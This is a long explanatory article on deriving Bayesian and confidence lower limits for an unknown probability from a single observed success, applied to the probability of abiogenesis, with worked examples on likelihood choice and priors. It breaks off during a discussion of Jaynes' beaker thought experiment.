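# Bayesian lower limits from a single observed event

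## A single success and an unknown probability

Statisticians sometimes have to estimate a probability from very few cases, or even from a single event. A Bayesian lower limit is a value that the unknown probability very likely exceeds. To calculate it, one starts with prior beliefs about the probability, updates them on the fact that the event occurred, and reads the limit from the resulting distribution. Physicists meet this problem when a detector registers the first instance of a rare process. The origin of life is the case with the least evidence.

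Earth is still the only confirmed example of abiogenesis, the origin of life from non-living matter, as Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) point out in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. No accepted theory lets anyone calculate its probability. According to Balbi and Lingam (2023), in *Beyond Mediocrity*, Carl Sagan and Christian de Duve thought that life arises almost wherever conditions allow, while Jacques Monod thought it a fluke. Some published estimates of the probability of abiogenesis per planet are many orders of magnitude smaller than one divided by the number of stars in the observable universe.

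The number of places where life could have started is large but uncertain. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, use 3 × 10¹¹ stars for our Galaxy and 2 × 10²² for the observable universe. Planets are probably at least as common as stars, but it is harder to say how many are suitable. Astronomers usually begin with the habitable zone, the range of orbits in which a planet like Earth could keep liquid water on its surface. According to a review by Fernandes, Johnson and colleagues (2025), *Are We There Yet?*, the Kepler space telescope team's final analysis gave 0.37 to 0.60 such planets per Sun-like star on a cautious definition of the zone. *Modeling the Impact of Unresolved Stellar Companions on Detection Sensitivity* (2026) gives lower figures, roughly 11% to 25%, depending on how common unseen companion stars are and how wide one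 draws the zone. Both estimates involve extrapolation, because Kepler had to observe a planet crossing its star three times. That ruled out orbits longer than 710 days, and much of the zone around the hotter Sun-like stars lies further out.

A planet in the habitable zone may not be habitable. Still, if only one star in a hundred had a suitable planet, the Galaxy would have three billion of them. If the "Rare Earth" hypothesis is right and life needs an unusual combination of conditions, there might be only a few.

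Balbi and Lingam argue that the existence of billions of planets does not show that life is common, because the chance of life arising on each planet could be small enough to cancel any number of planets. We therefore have to start from the fact that life arose at least once, and we ought to be able to learn something from that about how small the chance per planet can be.

### Trials, successes and the expected number

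A trial is one opportunity for the event to happen, and a success is a trial on which it did happen. For abiogenesis, each suitable planet is one trial. The per-trial probability, p, is the unknown chance that a single trial succeeds. The number of trials, N, includes those nobody has observed.

Multiplying the two gives the expected number of successes:

μ = N × p

This is the average number of successes if one could rerun the whole set of trials again and again. It is a different thing from the number that actually occurred. Suppose that there are a billion suitable planets and p is one in a billion, so that μ = 1. Some reruns of the Galaxy would then produce no life at all, some would produce it once and some several times. If every trial has the same p and the trials are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and so

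P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−μ)

The approximation is good when N is large and p is small. For μ = 1 it gives a 63% chance of life on at least one planet. The remaining 37% of reruns are lifeless, another 37% have life on exactly one planet, and 26% have it on more than one. When μ is far below 1, the chance of at least one success is very nearly μ, so a Galaxy with μ = 0.01 would produce life in about one rerun out of a hundred. Someone living in that rerun would, like us, find life on at least one planet.

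Real planets surely differ in how hospitable they are, so Balbi and Lingam interpret p as an average over places and times. Baak and Snoek show that the formula still holds for several classes of planet with different probabilities, provided that μ is the sum over the classes.

What counts as a trial is partly a matter of choice. One could count all 3 × 10¹¹ stars in the Galaxy, with p = 10⁻¹¹, or only three billion suitable planets, with p = 10⁻⁹. Both give μ = Np = 3, because a stricter standard lowers N and raises p by the same factor. Enlarging the region does change μ. The observable universe has about 70 billion times as many stars as the Galaxy, so for the same p its μ is larger by about that factor.

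### Bayes' rule, with a drawer of coins

Inferring an unknown probability from an observation requires Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Updating with Discrete Priors* (Orloff and Bloom, 2014), a reading for an introductory course at MIT, explains the rule with a drawer of five coins. Two are fair (type A), two are bent and land heads with probability 0.6 (type B), and one is bent further and lands heads with probability 0.9 (type C). Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it once without showing it, and reports heads. The problem is to infer which type it was.

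The prior is the probability of each type before the toss. Based on the contents of the drawer, it is 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result, heads, for each type. The posterior is the probability of each type after the toss. It equals the type's prior times its likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all three types.

| Coin | Prior | Likelihood of heads | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
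|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.62 | 1 |

Heads was most probable under type C, but C is still the least probable type after the toss because only one coin in five was a C. Its probability rose from 0.20 to 0.29, with most of the increase coming from A. Had the coin landed tails, the likelihoods for A, B and C would have been 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the posteriors 0.53, 0.42 and 0.05. All three types remain plausible after a single head, whereas a single tail would have nearly ruled out C.

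The same calculation can be done with odds. Heads is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as probable under C as under A, a ratio called the Bayes factor. The odds of C against A were 1 to 2 before the toss, and multiplying them by 1.8 gives 0.9 to 1. A large Bayes factor can still leave a hypothesis improbable. D'Agostini, in *Bayesian Inference in Processing Experimental Data*, gives the example of an HIV test that never misses an infection and wrongly flags 0.2% of healthy people. A positive result has a Bayes factor of 500. If the odds of infection were 1 to 1000 before the test, they are 1 to 2 after it, which is a probability of one third.

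Orloff and Bloom also ask, without answering, what one should conclude if nobody knew how many coins of each type were in the drawer. Abiogenesis poses the same problem. The likelihood is easy to write down once N and a description of the observation are settled, but nobody knows the distribution from which the value of p was drawn.

### The 95% lower limit and the confidence limit

The unknown p can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so three hypotheses are too few. Suppose instead that a drawer holds a hundred coins, numbered so that coin n lands heads n% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it once, and gets heads. Each coin had the same prior probability, so its posterior probability is proportional to its number. Coins 1 to 22 together now have a probability of 5%, and the remaining 95% belongs to coins that land heads more than 22% of the time.

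For this drawer and this toss, the lower limit is 0.22, the value that p exceeds with 95% posterior probability. When p can take infinitely many values, the sums become integrals, but the posterior is still proportional to the likelihood times the prior. The lower limit is the point with 5% of the posterior below it.

The classical counterpart is a confidence limit, which needs no prior. It excludes the values of p that would have made the observed result rare. For example, a coin that lands heads with probability 0.03 would have produced this result only 3% of the time. The usual 5% threshold excludes every value of p below 0.05, so the 95% lower confidence limit is 0.05. The Bayesian calculation gave 0.22 from the same toss.

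The two numbers differ because 0.22 is a statement about this coin, which anyone who accepts the prior can bet on, while 0.05 comes with a guarantee about the procedure. Cowan and Lista (2025) explain this guarantee in *Statistics*, their chapter of the Particle Data Group's standard reference for particle physicists. If the experiment were repeated many times, the limit would vary, but it would lie at or below the true value in at least 95% of repetitions. In this case, the rule is to announce "p is at least 0.05" after heads and to announce nothing after tails. If the true value is 0.03, the announcement is false, but it is made only 3% of the time. If the true value is 0.05 or more, the announcement is never false. The procedure does not give the probability that p exceeds 0.05 now that this coin has landed heads, because that requires a prior.

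For N trials with at least one success, the confidence limit is the value of μ at which 1 − e^(−μ) equals 0.05, which is 0.051. Baak and Snoek apply this limit to technological civilisations in the observable universe, which are later and presumably rarer than life itself. They explain it by imagining the history of the universe run many times. If μ were below 0.051, fewer than one run in twenty would contain any civilisation.

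### Why failures give only a ceiling and a success can give a floor

Surgeons face the opposite situation when a complication has never occurred. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that a series of operations without a complication does not mean the risk is zero. After n operations without the complication, for n above about 30, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is 3/n. Three hundred such operations are therefore compatible with a risk of up to 1%. The 3 comes from solving e^(−μ) = 0.05 for μ.

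A series of failures, however long, cannot show that the risk is at least some positive amount, because such a series is certain if p is zero and nearly certain if p is tiny. The table gives the probabilities of no success and of at least one success for several values of μ.

| Expected number μ | No success | At least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.051 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
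| 3 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |

Read as a likelihood, the "no success" column is highest at the smallest μ, so the observation counts against large values and never against small ones. A Bayesian can still find the point with 5% of the posterior below it, but that point comes from the prior, and the failures have only moved it down. Once a success has been observed, p cannot be zero, and values close to zero have a likelihood close to zero. This holds for any prior, so "at least one success" can only move the lower limit up.

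When μ, the expected number of events, is small, the likelihood is roughly proportional to p. A value of p ten times smaller therefore lowers the likelihood only by a factor of ten, and a prior that heavily favours tiny values can outweigh that. Above about μ = 3 the likelihood is almost flat, so the observation hardly distinguishes an expected number of ten from one of ten billion.

Cowan and Lista list confidence limits on μ for zero events and for one. With no events there is no lower limit, and the upper limit is 3.00. With one event the lower limit is 0.051 and the upper limit is 4.74. Only the lower limit applies to abiogenesis, because the upper limit assumes that someone checked every trial and found a single success, and nobody has checked the other planets.

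### What the answer depends on

Before calculating a lower limit on p, one must settle how to describe the observation, which prior to use, and how many trials there were.

The description matters because the likelihood is the probability of the observation as described. Suppose there are a billion suitable planets, and life arises on each with a probability of one in a billion. The probability that life arises on one planet named in advance is then 10⁻⁹, while the probability that it arises on at least one of the billion is 0.63. "Life arose on Earth" can describe either event. Whitmire (2025), in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, disputes the argument that, since we could only have found ourselves on a planet with life, the observation shows only that p is above zero.

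The prior takes the place of data that nobody has collected, so the lower limit on the unknown probability p depends heavily on which prior is used. Balbi and Lingam tried three priors, and for ten habitable planets their lower limits on p ranged from about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.11.

Since p is μ divided by the number of trials N, a lower limit on μ gives a lower limit on p that depends on N. This is true even of the confidence limit, which uses no prior. For μ = 0.051, p is about five in a million if the Galaxy has ten thousand suitable planets, and less than two in a hundred billion if it has three billion.

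## Four ways to describe one positive observation

Suppose a town has a million residents, who can catch an infection from animals but not from one another. Each resident has it, independently, with the same unknown probability p. Each resident is a trial, each infection is a success, and the number of trials N is 10⁶. A health officer reports one positive finding. What we can infer about p depends on how the officer obtained it.

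Suppose the officer took one name from the electoral roll and tested that person. The probability of a positive result is p. The other 999,999 residents play no part, since nobody has looked at them and nothing about them influenced the choice of name. Call this the picked-trial likelihood:

L = p

Now suppose that the officer tested the town's wastewater, with a method sensitive enough to register a single case. A positive result means that at least one resident has the infection, without showing who or how many. This is the familiar chance of at least one success in N trials, so the at-least-one likelihood is

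L = 1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

A more thorough officer tests everybody and finds exactly one case. For any particular resident, the probability of having the infection while the other N − 1 do not is p(1 − p)^(N−1). Any of the N residents could have been the single case, and these possibilities exclude one another, so their probabilities add up. The exactly-one likelihood is

L = Np(1 − p)^(N−1)

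Or perhaps the officer went to a hospital ward that admits only people with this infection and tested the first patient there. That test comes out positive whether the infection strikes one person in ten or one in a hundred thousand. The likelihood is 1 for every p above zero, which makes it the constant likelihood. (The fact that the ward had a patient at all is a different piece of information. Its likelihood is the at-least-one likelihood, because the ward stands empty only if nobody in town is infected.)

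With a single trial, N = 1, the picked-trial, at-least-one and exactly-one formulas all reduce to p. They differ only when there are other trials, which the officer may have ignored, lumped together or checked one by one.

### The four likelihoods for a million trials

| p | Picked trial | At least one | Exactly one | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ | 0.095 | 0.090 | 1 |
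| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.63 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ | 0.99995 | 0.00045 | 1 |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁴³² | 1 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, because normalising the posterior removes any constant that multiplies the whole column. So the small numbers under "picked trial" do not make that description worse than the others.

The picked-trial likelihood is proportional to p all the way up to p = 1, so the larger of two values of p always has the higher likelihood.

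The at-least-one likelihood rises in proportion to p and then flattens, which for this town happens at about p = 1/N, or one in a million. The wastewater test would almost certainly be positive whether one resident in a thousand or every resident had the infection, so a positive test cannot give an upper limit on p.

The exactly-one likelihood rises in the same way and then falls sharply. Raising p makes a first case more likely but makes it less likely that there are no others. The two effects balance where 1/p = (N − 1)/(1 − p), so the likelihood peaks at p = 1/N, with a height close to 1/e, or 0.37. At p = 10⁻³ the town should have about a thousand cases, and the chance of finding just one is less than 10⁻⁴³¹.

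When p is far below 1/N, the exactly-one and at-least-one columns are nearly the same, because a second case is far less probable than a first. At p = 10⁻⁹ the two likelihoods differ by one part in two thousand. The picked-trial likelihood is also proportional to p in this range, so the choice among these three descriptions matters only at larger values of p. Far below 1/N, only the constant likelihood differs substantially from the others.

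Suppose p = 10⁻³ and p = 10⁻⁹ have equal prior probability. The odds after one positive finding depend on how it was obtained. They favour the larger value by a million to one if the officer picked a name in advance, and by a thousand to one if the finding came from the wastewater. They remain even if it came from the visit to the ward. If the officer tested the whole town and found exactly one case, the larger value is practically ruled out.

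Raising the number of trials from a million to a billion moves the bend in the at-least-one likelihood and the peak of the exactly-one likelihood down to 10⁻⁹ but doesn't change the picked-trial or constant likelihoods. Brewer and colleagues plot the at-least-one likelihood for a million places where life could start, where p is the chance that a place produces conscious observers. They conclude that the existence of one observer supports values of p above about one in a million and provides little other information about p.

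### The urn and the sleeper

Balbi and Lingam use an urn to show how easily one of these descriptions can be mistaken for another. The urn contains a large number of red and white balls, well mixed, in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball and reports that it is white. If p is the fraction of white balls, the report has probability p, so this is the picked-trial likelihood. The standard estimate of p is successes divided by draws, here 1/1, and Balbi and Lingam think it rational to infer from it that nearly all the balls are white. This inference is weak, since an urn with equal numbers of red and white balls would produce the same report half the time. But, like a single toss that lands heads, the report counts against values of p below 0.05.

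They then change the story so that you have been asleep for an unknown time while somebody drew balls from the urn, and that person woke you on drawing the first white one. You see a white ball, as before, but this time you could not have seen a red one, because you would still have been asleep. If the urn has any white balls, somebody will eventually draw one, and you will have the same experience whether they make up nearly all of the urn or a billionth of it. The likelihood is therefore constant for any p above zero, and Balbi and Lingam call the white ball "essentially useless" for inferring p.

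This assumes that the drawing continues until a white ball appears. Suppose instead that it stops after N balls, and that you never wake if none of them is white. The probability that you wake is then 1 − (1 − p)^N. A bystander who knew the rules and saw you awake would use the at-least-one likelihood. There is dispute over whether you may use it yourself, and so count the runs in which you would never have woken. Balbi and Lingam use it to calculate their own lower limits on the probability of abiogenesis. It also agrees with their statement about the sleeper that a larger N does not make a high proportion of white balls more likely, but only reduces the smallest p compatible with waking to roughly 1/N.

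The white ball is much more informative if the person drawing kept count. Suppose the first white ball was the fortieth drawn. Thirty-nine reds followed by a white have probability p(1 − p)³⁹, which peaks at p = 1/40. If the plan had been to draw forty balls regardless of color, and exactly one was white, the likelihood would have been 40p(1 − p)³⁹. The factor of 40 cancels, so a Bayesian gets the same posterior from both procedures. Both likelihoods include the red balls, which the sleeper in the original story doesn't know about.

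### The principle of mediocrity

Many arguments that life is common rely on the principle of mediocrity, the assumption that our situation is not special and can be treated as a random draw from some larger set. Sebastian von Hoerner, a German radio astronomer, wrote in 1961 that anything that looks peculiar to us is one of many and probably average. For abiogenesis, this means that Earth is like the first white ball, a planet drawn at random from all the suitable ones that turned out to have life, so the picked-trial likelihood applies.

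If the likelihood of the observation is p, the 5% threshold used for confidence limits requires p to be at least 0.05, so in a Galaxy with three billion suitable planets, we should expect life on at least 150 million of them. With the same threshold, the at-least-one likelihood requires an expected number of only 0.051 inhabited planets in the entire Galaxy. The two limits differ by a factor of about three billion, the number of suitable planets.

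*Big Numbers and Induction in the Case for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, a philosophy of science paper, finds that arguments for extraterrestrial intelligence nearly always appeal openly to big numbers and often rely covertly on generalising from a single instance. The picked-trial likelihood shows why the two go together. Generalising from Earth gives a p that is not tiny, and multiplying it by billions of planets gives many inhabited worlds. Without the generalisation, the billions of planets only allow p to be smaller.

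In an interview with Cosmic Search, a magazine about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, von Hoerner said that the assumption that we are average has the best chance of being right, but that with N equal to one we have no idea how wrong it is. He was right about measured quantities, such as the time a civilisation needs to develop, because one measurement gives a guess at the average but cannot show how widely the values scatter. For a yes-or-no property, p alone fixes both the average and the scatter, so a single random draw can give a limit such as 0.05, though the claim that the draw was random is the weak point.

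Balbi and Lingam object that nobody has said what set the draw was made from. "Our situation" could mean that we are alive, that we are intelligent, or that we live on a planet with a particular chemistry, and the set could be all intelligent observers, all habitable planets or something else. Earth is one of a great many rocky planets, but it orbits a less common type of star than the small red M dwarfs, and it may be unusual in having both continents and oceans. Restricting the set to planets that resemble Earth would make it a tautology to say that Earth is typical of them.

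The choice of set can change the likelihood. If we draw from all suitable planets, the chance of getting one with life is p. If we draw from all civilisations, the chance is 1 whatever p is, because every civilisation lives on a planet with life. The same principle therefore gives the picked-trial likelihood for the first set and the constant likelihood for the second. The cosmologists' version uses civilisations. *Predictions from Quantum Cosmology* proposes that we treat ourselves as a civilisation picked at random from a collection of universes, in order to predict which constants of nature we should observe. Even if this works for constants of nature, it cannot reveal what fraction of planets have life. Balbi and Lingam add that the Galaxy may have only one intelligent species, in which case calling ourselves typical of that set tells us nothing. *Scientific alternatives to the anthropic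 principle* rejects the cosmologists' version on similar grounds. We are all typical of some sets and atypical of others, so the principle is too ambiguous to use until someone specifies the set.

Brewer and colleagues think that choosing the set is a less serious problem than it looks. They imagine Alice, who was born in Wales and knows that Wales and the USA exist, but has no idea how many people live in either. If she regards herself as a random member of their combined population, the likelihood of her Welsh birth is the Welsh fraction of that population. Starting from a uniform prior on this fraction, the probability that Wales is the larger country rises from 1/2 to 3/4. If she instead regards herself as a random member of the United Kingdom and North America together, the likelihood is the British fraction of the total multiplied by the Welsh fraction of the British, which is still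 proportional to the Welsh fraction. Similarly, if we drew Earth from all planets instead of only the suitable ones, the likelihood would be p times the fraction of planets that are suitable, which is still proportional to p. Enlarging the set therefore does no harm, but shrinking it does, and Brewer and colleagues require a set at least as large as is needed to answer the question.

One case in their example ought to worry anyone who applies the principle to Earth. Someone born in Monaco, home to about four people in a million, would conclude by the same steps that Monaco probably has more inhabitants than the USA. Brewer and colleagues accept this as ordinary bad luck, since any statistical method will mislead the few people who get unusual data. But if abiogenesis is very rare, the method misleads every observer, because they all live on the few planets where life arose. This is why Brewer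 and colleagues draw Alice from all observers, not from all planets, when they turn from countries to life in the universe, and so arrive at the at-least-one likelihood.

### How the trial was selected, and who looked at the others

The formulas are not in dispute, but to choose between them we need to know what led the observer to this particular trial and whether anyone examined the other trials.

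Someone who chooses a trial for reasons unconnected with its outcome can use the picked-trial likelihood. An astronomer could use it if she selected a planet by its size and orbit and found life there, provided that it was the first planet she tried. If she had already found no life on a thousand other planets, she would have to report those too, and her data would be one success in 1001 trials. According to *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011), a single case of life that arose independently of ours would be much stronger evidence than our own that abiogenesis is not extremely rare.

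The exactly-one likelihood applies most naturally to a planned survey. *Biosignature Surveys to Exoplanet Yields and Beyond* (2020) gives the general formula for any number of detections among the planets surveyed, under the simplifying assumptions that every star is equally likely to host a biosphere and that every detection is unambiguous. The formula estimates the fraction of planets with *detectable* biospheres, which is smaller than the fraction with life if some biospheres go undetected. If the telescope detected only half of them, one detection in N planets would put the likelihood peak for the fraction with life at p = 2/N. The paper also advises that, for a precise estimate, the number of planets surveyed should exceed one divided by the fraction found to have life. A survey with a single detection cannot meet this condition, however large it is, because the fraction found is 1/N.

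*On the Rate of Abiogenesis from a Bayesian Informatics Perspective* (2018) sets up a similar survey of Earth-like worlds but derives p from the rate λ at which life arises on a lifeless planet. The probability that life has arisen after a time t is p = 1 − e^(−λt). This is the at-least-one formula again, with the moments in a planet's history as the trials. Even if we had picked a planet in advance and found life on it, the likelihood would level off at large λ, so the finding would set no upper limit on the rate.

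Examining every trial does not prevent bias if the outcome determined which trials got into the sample. In *What if we find nothing?*, Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) consider someone who takes the three Solar System planets in a broadly defined habitable zone and counts Earth as a success and Venus and Mars as failures. This looks like exactly one success in three trials, with likelihood 3p(1 − p)², which peaks at p = 1/3. Angerhausen and colleagues describe the result as biased because we can exist as observers only on a planet with life. The sample is the Solar System because we live in it, and every observer will find at least one inhabited planet in their home system.

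The bias is large enough to reverse the conclusion. On the naive count, the observation is 15 times as probable under p = 1/3 as under p = 0.01. If we leave Earth out because it was bound to be a success, two failures in two trials remain and the likelihood is (1 − p)². The observation is then 2.2 times as probable under p = 0.01 as under p = 1/3.

The exactly-one likelihood does not apply to abiogenesis, because nobody has checked the other planets. The picked-trial likelihood is harder to assess. We did not pick Earth from a list without knowing what we would find there, but Whitmire, in *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, defends something close to a random draw by going back to the time before life began, when Earth was a typical member of the class of lifeless but suitable planets. However, the same could be said of any of those planets, and we go back to the early history of this one because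 we know that life began here. If that disqualifies the picked-trial likelihood, the choice is between the at-least-one likelihood and the constant one. Baak and Snoek, who agree with Whitmire that life on Earth is evidence, suggest calling the constant likelihood the "fate principle", because it assumes that we were always going to exist.

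## How the prior sets the lower limit

Turning the at-least-one likelihood, 1 − (1 − p)^N, into a lower limit requires a prior. The three that Balbi and Lingam tried belong to one family of power laws:

prior density ∝ p^(−a)

A larger exponent a gives more weight to small values of p. Their optimist, who thinks that life arises readily, uses the uniform prior, a = 0. Their pessimist, who thinks it was a fluke, uses the inverse-square prior, a = 2. Between them is an agnostic with the log-uniform prior, a = 1, which gives every power of ten the same weight. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives

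posterior density ∝ p^(−a) × [1 − (1 − p)^N]

The log-uniform and inverse-square priors would have infinite weight near zero, so Balbi and Lingam cut them off at p = 10⁻¹⁵, which is far less than one divided by the number of planets in the Galaxy. Their 95% lower limits on p are as follows.

| | Uniform (a = 0) | Log-uniform (a = 1) | Inverse-square (a = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 0.049 | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
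| N = 10 | 0.11 | 1.5 × 10⁻² | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| N = 10⁴ | 0.049 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| N = 10⁷ | 0.049 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Direct calculation agrees with every entry in the table to within about 6%. The preprint's text gives the agnostic's limit for ten million planets as 5.4 × 10⁻⁷, but the table's value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ is right. The calculation gives 1.06 × 10⁻⁷, and about 14% of the posterior lies below 5.4 × 10⁻⁷.

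An optimist who starts with a uniform prior learns almost nothing from the existence of life. With ten thousand planets, the likelihood is practically 1 for every p above 0.001, where the prior already had 99.9% of its weight. The lower limit rises noticeably only when there are very few planets, from 0.05 to 0.11.

The pessimist's lower limit stays within a factor of about five of the cutoff whatever N is, because 5% of the posterior is still close to the cutoff. The median moves much further. For ten thousand planets, the observation raises the median of the inverse-square distribution from 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, a factor of about 200,000. Balbi and Lingam's conclusion that neither the optimist nor the pessimist would change their beliefs much therefore holds for the pessimist's lower limit but not for the rest of the distribution.

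Only the agnostic's limit depends strongly on N, and it falls as N rises. The agnostic concludes that p is at least 1.5% if the Galaxy has ten suitable planets, but only at least one in ten million if it has ten million. Balbi and Lingam draw the slightly odd conclusion that the "Rare Earth" hypothesis, if true, would favour the view that life arises readily wherever it can.

### The log-uniform case by hand

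Take N = 10⁴. The posterior density is proportional to [1 − (1 − p)^N]/p, and the first step is to find its total weight. The fraction is the sum of a geometric series:

[1 − (1 − p)^N]/p = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)^(N−1)

Integrating the terms from p = 0 to p = 1 gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/N. For large N their sum is about ln N + 0.577, which here is 9.21 + 0.577 = 9.79. Starting the integral at 10⁻¹⁵ instead of zero lowers the sum by only about 10⁻¹¹, so the cutoff can be ignored.

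The lower limit is the value of p with 5% of the total below it, and 5% of 9.79 is 0.489. When p is well below 1/N, the likelihood is about Np, and dividing by p leaves the constant N. The weight below p is therefore about Np, which gives Np = 0.489 and a limit of 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. This is a little too low, because the likelihood starts to bend before p reaches 1/N. A better expression for the weight below p is

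Np − (Np)²/4 + (Np)³/18 − …

Setting this equal to 0.489 gives Np = 0.56, so the limit is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵.

For ten million planets the total is 16.12 + 0.577 = 16.70, and 5% of it is 0.835. The same expression then gives Np = 1.06. A thousand times as many planets has raised Np only from 0.56 to 1.06, since the total weight grows with the logarithm of N, and so the limit on p has fallen by a factor of about 530. (That Np changes so little is the reason a single success can say something about the expected number of successes even when N is uncertain.)

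### One success is worth one power of p

The agnostic's limit does not depend on the cutoff and the pessimist's does. The reason is how the posterior behaves near zero. There the likelihood is Np, so one success multiplies the prior by p and turns p^(−a) into p^(1−a). The weight that this puts between the cutoff c and some small value p is proportional to

- [p^(2−a) − c^(2−a)]/(2 − a), if a is not 2
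- ln(p/c), if a = 2

If a is below 2, the term with c vanishes as c goes to zero, so lowering an already small cutoff barely changes the limit. If a is 2 or more, the weight near zero grows without bound as c falls, and the limit falls too. Before the observation, the dividing line was a = 1, because the prior lacks the factor of p that the observation adds.

The table gives the 95% lower limit for ten thousand planets with two cutoffs.

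| Exponent a | Cutoff 10⁻¹⁵ | Cutoff 10⁻³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.5 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| 3 | 1.05 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.05 × 10⁻³⁰ |

For a = 2, the posterior is proportional to 1/p near zero, so each power of ten from the cutoff up to about 1/N has equal weight. With a cutoff of 10⁻¹⁵, this range spans roughly eleven powers of ten. The lowest 5% of it covers 0.56 of a power, so the lower limit is 10^0.56 = 3.6 times the cutoff. With a cutoff of 10⁻³⁰, the range spans 26 powers, 5% of it is 1.3, and the limit is 20 times the cutoff. In both cases the limit is a modest multiple of the cutoff, which was chosen for convenience, so a pessimist's lower limit mostly reflects that choice.

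Just below a = 2, the rule holds in theory but not in practice. With a = 1.9 and no cutoff, the limit for ten thousand planets is 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is below the cutoff that Balbi and Lingam used. The cutoff can be ignored only if it is far below the limit calculated without it.

### Ignorance of which quantity?

The exponent matters a great deal, but ignorance of p does not determine it. The usual argument for a particular exponent is that no value of p should be favoured over another. The same ignorance can be expressed in several variables, though, and a prior that is uniform in one is generally not uniform in another.

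The lower limit on p, the fraction of suitable planets that develop life, depends on which quantity is assumed to be uniformly distributed. Treating all values of p as equally likely gives the uniform prior. Treating all values of 1/p from 1 to 10¹⁵ as equally likely gives the pessimist's prior, whose density in p is proportional to 1/p² because a small interval dp in p corresponds to an interval dp/p² in 1/p. Treating every number of zeros after the decimal point in p as equally likely leads to the log-uniform prior. Someone who knows nothing about abiogenesis could choose any of these priors. With ten thousand planets, they would conclude that p is at least 0.05 under the uniform prior, 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ under the pessimist's prior, or 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ under the log-uniform prior.

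Brewer (2018), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, criticised the prior behind an estimate published by the astronomers Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis. They had put a uniform prior on q, the chance that life begins on an Earth-like planet within a fixed interval of 200 million years. Brewer restated this prior in terms of T, the expected waiting time until life begins. Because q is roughly the interval divided by T, the uniform prior on q becomes a density proportional to 1/T², which heavily favours short waits. He also questioned whether anyone really ignorant about q would accept the uniform prior, since it makes a q between 0.49 and 0.51 exactly as plausible as a q between 0 and 0.02 and all but rules out values near one in a million.

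The physicist Edwin Jaynes spent much of his career on this difficulty. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Jaynes called it "the old problem of arbitrariness" and argued that decision theory would lack a satisfactory foundation until someone solved it. The textbook chapter *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012) still describes translating prior information into a unique prior as the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

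### Jeffreys' rule

The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a recipe that gives the same answer in every variable. Kipping (2026), in *The Catastrophic Consequences of Agnosticism for Life Searches and a Possible Workaround*, states it for surveys of other planets. The prior density should be proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, a measure of how sharply the probabilities of the possible results change when the parameter changes a little. (With several parameters, one takes the determinant of a matrix.) For a single trial that succeeds with probability p, this gives

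prior density = 1/(π√(p(1 − p)))

Applying the recipe to 1/p or ln p and converting back gives the same curve, so the conflict between variables disappears. Near zero the density goes as p^(−1/2), so a = 1/2. That is well below 2, and the prior needs no cutoff even before the observation. The lower limits on p are 0.082 for ten planets, 0.0075 for ten thousand and 0.0062 for ten million. Under this prior, life has almost certainly arisen on more than one in 170 suitable planets. When N is large, the observation adds little to that conclusion, because the prior alone already gives a lower limit of 0.0062.

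This is probably not the right use of the recipe. Fisher information depends on the experiment, and the density above was derived from the picked-trial likelihood. The Fisher information for the at-least-one likelihood gives a prior with nearly all its weight below a few times 1/N, and the lower limit for ten thousand planets becomes 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, almost three hundred times lower. It is also strange for a prior meant to express ignorance of chemistry to depend on the number of planets in the Galaxy.

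Maxwell (2011), in *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter*, notes that Jeffreys suggested a density proportional to 1/λ for any parameter λ that can only be positive, but one proportional to 1/√λ when λ is the average number of events in a Poisson process. The expected number of inhabited planets fits both descriptions. Since p is that number divided by N, the two suggestions correspond to a = 1 and a = 1/2.

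### Beakers, and the upper end

Another way to choose the prior is to consider what p depends on. Kipping and Lewis (2024), in *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, retell a thought experiment by Jaynes about an unknown chemical and a bench full of beakers of water. One would expect the chemical to dissolve in nearly every beaker or in almost none. For it to dissolve in half of them, the small differences in temperature and pressure along the bench would have to straddle the point at which it starts to dissolve. By the same reasoning, abiogenesis should occur on nearly all Earth-like planets or on almost none, so p should be close to 0 or close to 1.

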